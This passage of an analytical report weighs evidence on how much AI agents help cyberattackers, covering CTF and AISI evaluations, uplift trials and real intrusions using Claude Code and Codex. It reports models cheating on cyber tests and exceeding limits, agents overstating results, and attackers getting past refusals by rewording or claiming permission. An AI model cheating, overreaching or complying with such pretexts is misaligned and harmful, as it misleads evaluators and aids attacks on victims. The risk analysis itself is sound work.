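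Alias2-mini is a moderately capable model, chosen because a stronger one would have solved the easier puzzles in any harness. But Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with several models in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. They built their own attack agents and compared them with Claude Code on 30 web-hacking puzzles. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the purpose-built agents, and struggled with the same kinds of puzzle. An attacker may therefore gain little by building a special harness. A tester who runs a model in a very simple harness, as AISI does for its time horizons, may be measuring something weaker than the product anyone can install.

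### What makes scores too high

Every CTF puzzle has a solution, and the agent's instructions usually make that clear. In AISI's ranges, too, experts have arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain. A real attacker doesn't know whether a target has a usable flaw, or when to give up.

Suppose an agent breaks into half of its test targets and each attempt costs $10, so each success costs $20. If only one real company in 20 has the kind of flaw in the test, the agent will succeed in 2.5% of attempts, a twentieth of its test score, and each success will cost $400. That may still be a bargain for a criminal, and a quick scan could rule out companies without the flaw.

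Some models have also been trained on the answers, because people publish solutions to old CTF puzzles and these can end up in training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes CTFusion, a project that compares results on fixed puzzles with results in live competitions. CTFusion detected 71 cases of memorised solutions, and leaving them out lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points. Memorisation cannot explain every success, though, since the survey also reports that an agent called STRIATUM-CTF finished first out of 22 teams in a live university contest.

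Models also cheat, which AISI defines as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts. AISI used another model to search the records and treats the rates as minimums, since the search may have missed some cases. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

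AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand and know of no cheating that has inflated the scores. Other testers may be less careful. The US government's CAISI searched its past evaluations and found several cases of models cheating successfully on coding and cyber tests. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because the models in AISI's study did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

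Cheating doesn't always make a score a misleading measure of risk. An agent that finds a published answer hasn't shown that it can attack a new target, but one that breaks in by an unintended route may have shown a skill that a real attacker would value. It may also have shown that it will attack things nobody told it to attack. In one AISI test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model went so far outside its limits that it set off a security alert at AISI.

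The largest difference between these tests and a well-run company is that the tests have no active defenders. In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that CTFs represent defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. AISI's ranges still had none in July 2026. The lack of monitoring also affects how to interpret results from large token budgets, because an agent that needs 30 million tokens to cross a network makes a great many attempts that a defender could notice.

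*AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives some idea of how agents behave when they face defences. The agents it tested could alter their attack code to get past a machine's protections, but they left warning signals, lost track of long attack chains and varied a lot from one run to the next.

### Tests with live opponents

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had the administrator password for its team's machine, while the attacker had only the address of the other team's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if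 their machine's services stopped working.

The table treats each team in each match as one case, which gives 46. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

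Defenders fixed flaws about twice as often as attackers broke in, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But many defenders broke something in the process, and a fix is little use to a company if it takes down its web shop. If a defence counts as successful only when the services keep running, the defenders' advantage disappears.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that there is then no significant difference between attack and defence, and they present this as evidence against claims that AI favours attackers. I don't think 46 cases are enough to support that. In the strictest comparison, attackers succeeded 13 times and defenders 7, and with so few cases even a gap that wide could be due to chance. The matches were also very short. Twelve ended in draws, most often because neither team had captured anything, and only one agent gained full control of its opponent's machine. *Cybersecurity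 AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) ran 20-minute matches between different models, and 40 to 50% of those were also draws. A draw can mean that two strong teams blocked each other's attacks or that two weak ones achieved nothing.

The later *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an attacking agent on full networks in several cyber ranges, first alone and then against AI agents that tightened settings, watched for intruders and responded to them. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the best defensive setup. In a military scenario, it went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. The defence was less effective on a simulated company network, where the attacker took 45% fewer machines and needed about three times as long.

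The defenders had unusual advantages. In one arrangement, a single agent had administrator access to every machine on the network and could change them all at once. Few small companies have anyone who could do that within minutes of an attack. On the company network, one defender, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and then locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

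Given these results, I put much less weight on the undefended scores when judging the risk to a bank with a security team on duty at night. For a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, the undefended range may be fairly realistic.

### Finding the steps that matter

Better defenders would make the tests more realistic, but a score would still not measure how much an agent helps with an attack as a whole. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure that. They compare it to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods.

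First, the analyst chooses a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, after studying recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and reports of major incidents. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.

The analyst then divides each attack into steps and looks for the bottlenecks, which are the steps that take attackers the most time, labour or expertise, or are hard to repeat against many victims. Next, the analyst designs tests for those steps. A test might compare how long a step takes a model, or a person with the model's help, with how long it takes a person using ordinary tools. Finally, the analyst combines the savings into one score for the model, giving more weight to the steps and attacks that matter most.

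The table shows why we concentrate on expensive steps. It compares the costs of a hypothetical extortion attack carried out by hand and with each of two agents.

| Step | By hand | Agent writes the emails for free | Agent halves the cost of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the victim | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Write the emails | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Obtain a working exploit | $9,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
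| Spread through the network unseen | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Negotiate and launder the payment | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$19,500** | **$15,500** |

The email-writing agent does its step perfectly and saves 2.5% of the total cost of an attack, while the exploit-writing agent does only half of its step and saves 22.5%. A gang with $200,000 could afford 10 attacks by hand. The savings from the email agent would not pay for an eleventh, while those from the exploit agent would bring the number to almost 13.

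The bottleneck also changes. If exploits became free, the attack would cost $11,000, including $8,000 for spreading through the network, and further progress in writing exploits would save nothing. Different attackers also have different bottlenecks. A gang with no Japanese speaker may be unable to attack Japanese companies at all, so the free email writer could be worth more to that gang than the exploit writer.

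Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method with 50 new challenges, written so that no model could have seen them before. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12: both trivial ones, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor give much help with a serious one. They also argued that testers focus too much on exploits and too little on hiding from defenders and keeping access to a machine, where AI might save attackers a good deal of effort.

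The Gemini result is now mainly of historical interest because later models are far stronger. The trial also did not fully apply the method, since Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often the model succeeded rather than how much money or time it saved, and allowed it only 30 commands per attempt.

Experts can also estimate risk from test scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) piloted this approach by showing cybersecurity experts tasks of increasing difficulty that a model could solve. For each level of difficulty, the experts estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one particular step of an attack. Murray and colleagues later used benchmarks in a similar way across whole attack chains, but had to reject most of the available benchmarks, many of which used multiple-choice questions or relied on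 another model for marking. This method produces the numbers required for a risk model, but they are experts' guesses about what people could do with the tool. Researchers can check some of these guesses by giving people the tool and observing what they do.

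## Do AI tools make people more capable attackers?

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign participants at random to work with or without an AI tool. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in whether they have the tool, so a clear gap between their results is an effect of the tool.

### A trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, and the participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours for three attack chains,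 which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents, so the models could suggest commands or write programs, but participants had to run them against the target, interpret the output and decide what to ask next.

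The differences between people with and without AI in completing whole attack chains were mostly not statistically significant. The table shows the main results by skill level.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion with AI, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
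| Speed with AI, among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going. If they are right, chatbots may have a larger effect on how many people try to become attackers than on how well each one performs. A trial cannot measure the effect on how many people try, because the researchers choose the number of participants.

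The speed figures are also not statistically significant, and they compare only people who finished. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they lower the AI group's average speed, so AI could speed up a given person by more than 2.2 times. But so few people finished in either group that the speedup could just as easily be smaller.

### How much a null result tells us

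A difference is "not statistically significant" when luck could fairly easily have produced one as large even if the tool did nothing. That is different from showing that the tool does nothing, and a small trial will often miss a real effect. By the usual conventions, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. The number of people they need is then roughly:

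people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who succeed without AI, and p₂ is the share who succeed with it. The gaps in the table below match RAND's results on the easiest chain, but the starting rates are invented.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | About 71 |
| 40% | 58% | About 118 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |

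RAND's 157 participants make about 78 per group, which would be just enough for the first row if all of them had been novices, but the trial divided them by skill. If each group had 39 novices, the trial would have about a 55% chance of detecting a real rise in their success rate from 10% to 28%, and about a 10% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%.

The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between the two groups' gains, each of which is itself a difference. If everyone started at 10%, confirming the 13-point gap would take around 240 people in each of four groups, or nearly 950 in all. Aguirre and colleagues appropriately describe the evidence as limited.

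The null result on the harder chains deserves more weight. If none of 78 people with AI finish a chain, the true success rate is very probably below 4%. Even if two finish, it is probably below 9%. The chatbots of 2025 therefore did not enable ordinary people to complete these chains in a day. They may still have helped people get partway, which a count of finished attacks would not show.

### Counting steps instead of finished attacks

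Che, Poveda and colleagues used a finer measure in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. They designed eight tasks that a "script kiddie", a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's programs, might realistically attempt. The tasks covered five MITRE ATT&CK tactics, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers then compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet.

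In 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also got further in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only suggestive. A separate analysis, which treated the eight tasks as eight small studies, estimated that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it 59% of the time, with a confidence interval of 46% to 72%. That interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks.

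Among the people who completed tasks in both settings, the weaker performers closed on average 47% of the gap to the best. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever tools they have. But if the gain is real, the code helped weaker performers most, which fits the larger gain for novices in RAND's trial.

The contrast between completing steps and completing a whole task also appears in biology, where researchers have run more of these studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI did not significantly improve the main outcome but gave a modest benefit at intermediate stages. In a computer-based study with 57 novices,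 those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. People with AI seem to improve at parts of a hard task well before many of them can finish it.

An extra step is worth less to an attacker than a finished attack, since someone who gets through three steps out of five has stolen nothing. The result matters mainly as an early sign, because a somewhat better tool could take the same person through the remaining steps.

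### What can distort an uplift study

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so RAND's trial was larger than most. The interviewees described nine kinds of difficulty, several of which apply directly to cyber trials.

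The least familiar problem is that the tool can change during the experiment. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a hosted model can be updated without notice, as can its safety filters or the instructions around it. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study with public models that could run code and install tools. The same model later began to refuse far more often, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If an update affects all participants equally, the trial still measures the average effect of a changing product. Otherwise, the update can bias comparisons between groups. For example, if most novices took part in the autumn and most technical people in the winter, after a stricter filter was introduced, the novices would seem to gain more from AI even if both groups had the same aptitude for using it.

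The models in RAND's trial could have changed while it was running, because it lasted about five months and involved at least five models. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study.

It is also hard to keep AI away from the control group, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If AI raises success from 10% to 28%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the measured gap shrinks from 18 points to about 14, and the number of people needed per group to detect it rises from 71 to about 121. Researchers can lend participants locked-down laptops, or let them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI.

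The tools a control group may use matter even when everyone follows the rules. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what AI adds beyond conventional tools. A control group with only a search engine therefore suits a study of beginners better than a study of working criminals.

The participants are also stand-ins, because researchers cannot recruit ransomware gangs. They use students or professionals instead, who have different incentives and may give up sooner. Participants also vary in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial can therefore understate how much the same tool will help once its users get better at using it.

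Participants also know whether they have AI. Those who have it may persist longer because they expect it to work, which could explain part of the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. This distorts estimates of the model's technical contribution, but predictions of crime should probably include it, because real beginners will have the same expectations.

A trial has to limit the routes an attacker can take, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on another. The targets may also be too artificial. The interviewee with the cybersecurity study said that uplift measured in an unrealistic setting would not matter.

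Trials are also harder to keep up to date than benchmarks. Testers can run a new model on an old benchmark within days, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. When RAND published its results in May 2026, the newest models in its trial were from the previous summer, and many people had moved from chatbots to coding agents.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

RAND therefore reran the same challenges without the participants, giving them to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that people with chatbots had almost never finished in eight hours. Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and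 stepped in only occasionally when a process hung.

Some of the speed may have been accidental, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. They treat this as a finding about attackers, who might reuse the traces of an earlier break-in. It also means that at least one result did not come from a clean target.

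The title's claim about novices is an inference, because no novice took part in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues reason that their prompts contained nothing a novice could not have written, so a novice who can install Claude Code could have got the same result. That is plausible, but the people typing the prompts had designed the challenges or at least knew them well, so they may have worded requests better and recognised sooner that an agent was stuck than a novice would. A novice might also give up after a refusal, or interrupt an agent that would have succeeded.

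The best evidence on this gap comes from a 24-hour contest on a university campus. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants, who could use a chat assistant built on three Claude models. They also ran four kinds of autonomous agent with the same three models on the same 17 new puzzles. The comparison therefore mainly shows the difference between a person directing a model through a chat and an agent directing it alone.

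The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. That agent was a proprietary security product, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, enough for third place. The comparison was not quite equal, because the agents could make up to three attempts at each puzzle and the researchers had converted the puzzles into a format the agents could read. Even so, an ordinary coding agent working without people outscored most of the human teams, which had the same models to work with.

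The chat records help explain why. Contestants had expected to work through problems together with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported back within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. They were mainly relaying commands and results between the model and the computer, which an agent does faster by running the commands itself. This supports RAND's inference that people were holding the chatbots back.

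But the records also include people who would probably have used an agent poorly. The weakest teams often submitted the same puzzle repeatedly without adding anything, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices. Such habits should matter less with an agent that can test its own ideas, although someone still has to notice when the agent is following a false lead.

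There is very little direct evidence on how agents affect what novices can do. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student for almost a year as she learned to solve security puzzles with CAI, a security harness, and compared her with 29 people who had tried the same puzzles in a national contest. It concluded that the agent made it easier to get started. However, the student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so she was new to hacking but not to computing. In a real case, a low-skilled attacker used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

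This evidence makes it likely that novices gain much more from an agent than they did from a chatbot, but nobody has measured how much more. The title of RAND's paper overstates its result, because the experiment compared an agent with people and did not compare people who had an agent with people who didn't. A trial that made the second comparison could be small. If only a third of novices with Claude Code could finish an attack chain that 2% finish without it, fewer than 30 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

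### Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's trial and Che and colleagues' experiment both hint that beginners gain most, but Hack The Box, a training platform, reports nearly the opposite. In its three-day NeuroGrid contest, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them faced 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the AI advantage in speed and output was greatest among experienced teams, while weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

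These figures cover many more teams than either experiment, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those that set up agents were probably keener and more skilled in other ways. An open contest also attracts casual entrants who solve very little, and most of them probably had no agent, which alone would make the AI teams look better. Across all active teams, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high for those with AI as for those without. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.7, with solve rates of 27% and 16%. The lower ratio is probably closer to AI's actual effect, because strong teams are likely to differ less in commitment. However, if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the AI group in that comparison had only six teams.

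Tang and colleagues describe NeuroGrid as a contest for AI agents only, so the two sets of teams may not have competed under the same conditions. Hack The Box also sells training to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI makes skilled people more valuable. IT Brief quotes the firm's own analysis, and the headline ratios are hard to reconcile because AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, yet had a solve rate more than three times as high.

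In the campus contest, experience with AI seemed to make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among participants with low security expertise, 91% of those with high AI expertise solved more than one puzzle, compared with 15% of those without it. But Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and "high" meant more than five, so the people in that group were not really new to security. The groups were also small, with only 19 of the 41 participants counting as experienced with AI. And because everyone had the assistant, the contest cannot show how they would have done without it.

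Differences in task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. People gain little from help with tasks they can already do, or with tasks they still can't do even with help. On RAND's easiest chain, technical people may have needed AI less, while novices had the most to gain. On the harder chains, nobody gained much. In Hack The Box's data, the advantage for mid-level teams was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times. This explanation would fit all of these results, though none of the studies set out to test it. It also suggests that as agents improve, the largest gains will shift to harder attacks, and novices will complete attacks that now require a professional.

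### How often the models refused

RAND's participants used models with their safeguards on, unlike the agents in most of AISI's capability tests, so the results reflect any effect the safeguards had. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made people less efficient, so a trial with the safeguards off might have found more uplift.

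Che and colleagues found far fewer refusals. They divided each task into small steps that looked harmless on their own, and the ten models they tested rarely refused, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns when asked in a separate evaluation. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues openly asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit, OpenAI's filters stopped most attempts. How often a model refuses seems to depend heavily on how people ask. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that this is a particular problem for coding agents, because a harmful request can look like ordinary technical work.

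Inexperienced users also run into refusals more often. In the campus contest, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience. One of them asked for a target's social security number, and the model declined. Refusals may therefore hold back beginners most, the group covered by developers' thresholds for unskilled attackers. Refusals are much less effective against someone who has learned how to phrase a request, and other people can copy that person's wording.

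Developers have also tightened access since RAND's rerun, which describes AI capabilities as of April 2026. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, updated on 28 October 2026, reports that every American frontier developer it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. A novice who typed RAND's prompts into Claude Code today might not get as far. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that took full control of Booz Allen's test network, is still free to download, and a novice could ask a chatbot how to set it up.

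## What have attackers done with coding agents?

Claude Code and Codex log each session on the machine where they run. Anyone who gains access to that machine can read what an attacker typed and which commands the agent ran. Researchers have used such logs to reconstruct several real attacks in detail. AI developers hold similar records of how people use their models. They sometimes publish summaries, but outsiders can rarely check them.

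Neither the logs researchers obtain nor the cases developers publish are a representative sample of attacks. Researchers usually got the logs because an attacker left a server open or broke into a server whose owner noticed, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented. Developers tend to publish their most striking cases. A log also shows what the agent did, but not what the attacker would have done without the agent.

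### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

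The operators chose the targets, and software they had built split each attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude Code. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also published by Anthropic, gives more detail. The agent exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected keys and access tokens, used them to reach other systems, and packaged tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final download.

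Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, the agent works for one to four hours, and a human spends two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the next step. If staff time had been the group's only limit, cutting it by 80 to 90% would have allowed five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so somebody had to check everything.

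Anthropic cites the agents' speed, which peaked at several requests per second, as part of its evidence for this autonomy. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scanning tools also work much faster than people. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which is better evidence because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

Outsiders cannot check any of this against the original records. The 2025 report lists no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file names that other defenders could search for, and some security researchers disputed its claims for that reason. The account by Guru and colleagues is more specific but rests on the same private records. Anthropic has since published indicators for several newer cases. IAPS considers the campaign a notable step but says its impact is unknown.

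A well-resourced state group could probably have carried out these break-ins by hand. The agents seem mainly to have let it attack more organisations at once with fewer people.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

The evidence is better for a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered files from servers the attacker had controlled. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the files include 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

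That is 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt, so a person was steering the agent fairly closely. Claude Code helped write exploits and map the agencies' networks. On one server, it found a scheduled task it could alter and used it to help the attacker gain full administrator rights, according to SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands.

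The attacker also used a custom 17,550-line program to send data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 structured reports. These reports may have helped the attacker as much as the hacking did, because one person could hardly have read so much material in seven weeks.

Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent and flagged requests to delete logs, but it complied when the attacker claimed to be doing legitimate security work. SOCRadar estimates that about 40 minutes passed between the refusal and the first live commands.

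The harm is disputed. Gambit says the attacker took 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure, if correct, must include companies, dead people or duplicates. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This makes it likely that someone used Claude against these agencies, but it doesn't confirm the size of the theft.

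We also don't know how skilled the attacker was. An experienced intruder could probably have broken into some of the agencies without an agent, but breaking into nine and sorting the results in seven weeks would normally take a team.

### A low-skilled attacker and 14 companies

The attacker who used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies left an even fuller record. He had installed the agents on a server he had taken over. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working folder and gave the copy to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. Their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, is based on more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts, the agents' commands and the models' written reasoning.

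The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude would then research the target's exposed services, look for possible flaws, write exploit code, check that it worked and collect data. Codex had a smaller role, mostly researching, reviewing reports and examining machines, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*.

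OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill that the attacker appeared to lack. His vague prompts alone wouldn't prove this, since an expert in a hurry might write similar ones, but his other mistakes make it more convincing. Help Net Security reports that he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name and LinkedIn profile, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

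He did have some practice at breaking into other people's systems, though. His copy of Claude Code came from a software developer's server that he had broken into in February 2026, and he had archives of other stolen copies. However, the logs show that Claude helped him with the developer's server too.

The safeguards rarely stopped him. Claude blocked nine requests for policy reasons and Codex blocked one, but he usually got past a block by rewording the request. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access, and a report that estimated what each victim's data was worth. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

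Without an agent, he could have tried ready-made exploits from a tool like Metasploit, and some would probably have worked, but he would have struggled to adapt them to 14 different companies. RAND's researchers inferred from their own tests that someone who types simple prompts can get results well beyond their own skill, and this attack is the best real example. OALABS adds that the models he used were at least one generation old and that less restrictive ones, such as Kimi, could probably have done the same. If so, coding agents helped this attacker a great deal, but losing access to Claude alone would have set him back less than losing access to all of them.

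### Stealing passwords and keys in bulk

Other attackers have used agents to build and repair their tools, but used ordinary software to carry out the attacks. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) describes a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It held more than 13,000 files from an operation that scanned millions of websites for a known flaw called React2Shell. The operation had broken into more than 900 companies and collected settings files, which often contain passwords and access keys. Its cloud storage held more than 30,000 uniquely named files from 12 days in April.

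The operator used Claude Code mostly for maintenance, such as reading the scanner's code, working out why it was missing targets, reviewing its test results and writing documentation. The scanner itself delivered the exploits. The DFIR Report judged the operator disciplined and technically competent. Traces of earlier storage suggest the business was already running in September 2025, before React2Shell became public that December. The operator could probably have done most of this without an agent, though the repairs would have taken longer.

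Some victims suffered serious harm. The server held social security numbers, tax documents and bank details belonging to clients of one victim, a tax advisory firm. It also held data from two payment companies, but The DFIR Report couldn't establish how the attacker got into those companies' systems, so those thefts shouldn't be attributed to the scanner or to Claude.

A less skilled operator tried something similar. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines logs and files that many attackers left behind, including a French speaker who used AI to turn public research on React2Shell into a tool for stealing credentials. Talos rated him a novice-to-intermediate programmer. His tool mislabelled vulnerabilities, and some of its features didn't work as described, but it still collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on its target list. He probably gained more from AI than the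 operator behind Bissa, even though he did far less damage.

Some attackers don't need an exploit. An operation called Zerofot used a scanner built with Codex and Claude Code to search the internet for files that people had left exposed by mistake. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, it collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 machines, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. In September, Google described a faster operation in which a criminal group used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Criminals have long run automated scanners, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the speed came from AI.

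### A ransomware operator's assistant

Gambit's next report, from August 2026, describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in six organisations in late June. Gambit links the operator, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a service that supplies criminals with ransomware. The victims included an Australian energy utility, a food services company and a manufacturer.

In this case, the agent helped most with understanding what was on the victims' networks. It picked out the servers that held backups and controlled user accounts. At one company, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude pointed to the production database and the store of client documents. Claude then made compressed copies of two databases, transferred one copy to the operator's machine, and deleted that copy from the victim's server.

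Claude made its worst mistake at the utility, where it tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that controls traffic into and out of a network. When its commands failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which nobody could reach the firewall. Such an outage can alert a victim to the intruder, but it also does damage that the attacker may not have wanted. If agents make attackers clumsier, victims could lose more from each break-in even when the attackers gain nothing.

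On the victims' systems, Claude also left descriptions of its own reconnaissance and labels that could give the attack away. In another break-in, it recognised that it was working on a live system without confirmed permission and refused to continue. The operator tried again, this time claiming to have permission, and Claude complied.

Ransomware gangs found backups and copied databases long before coding agents existed. An operator who already had access to these networks could probably have done the same work without a coding agent, though more slowly, and might have kept the firewall running.

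### CyberXero

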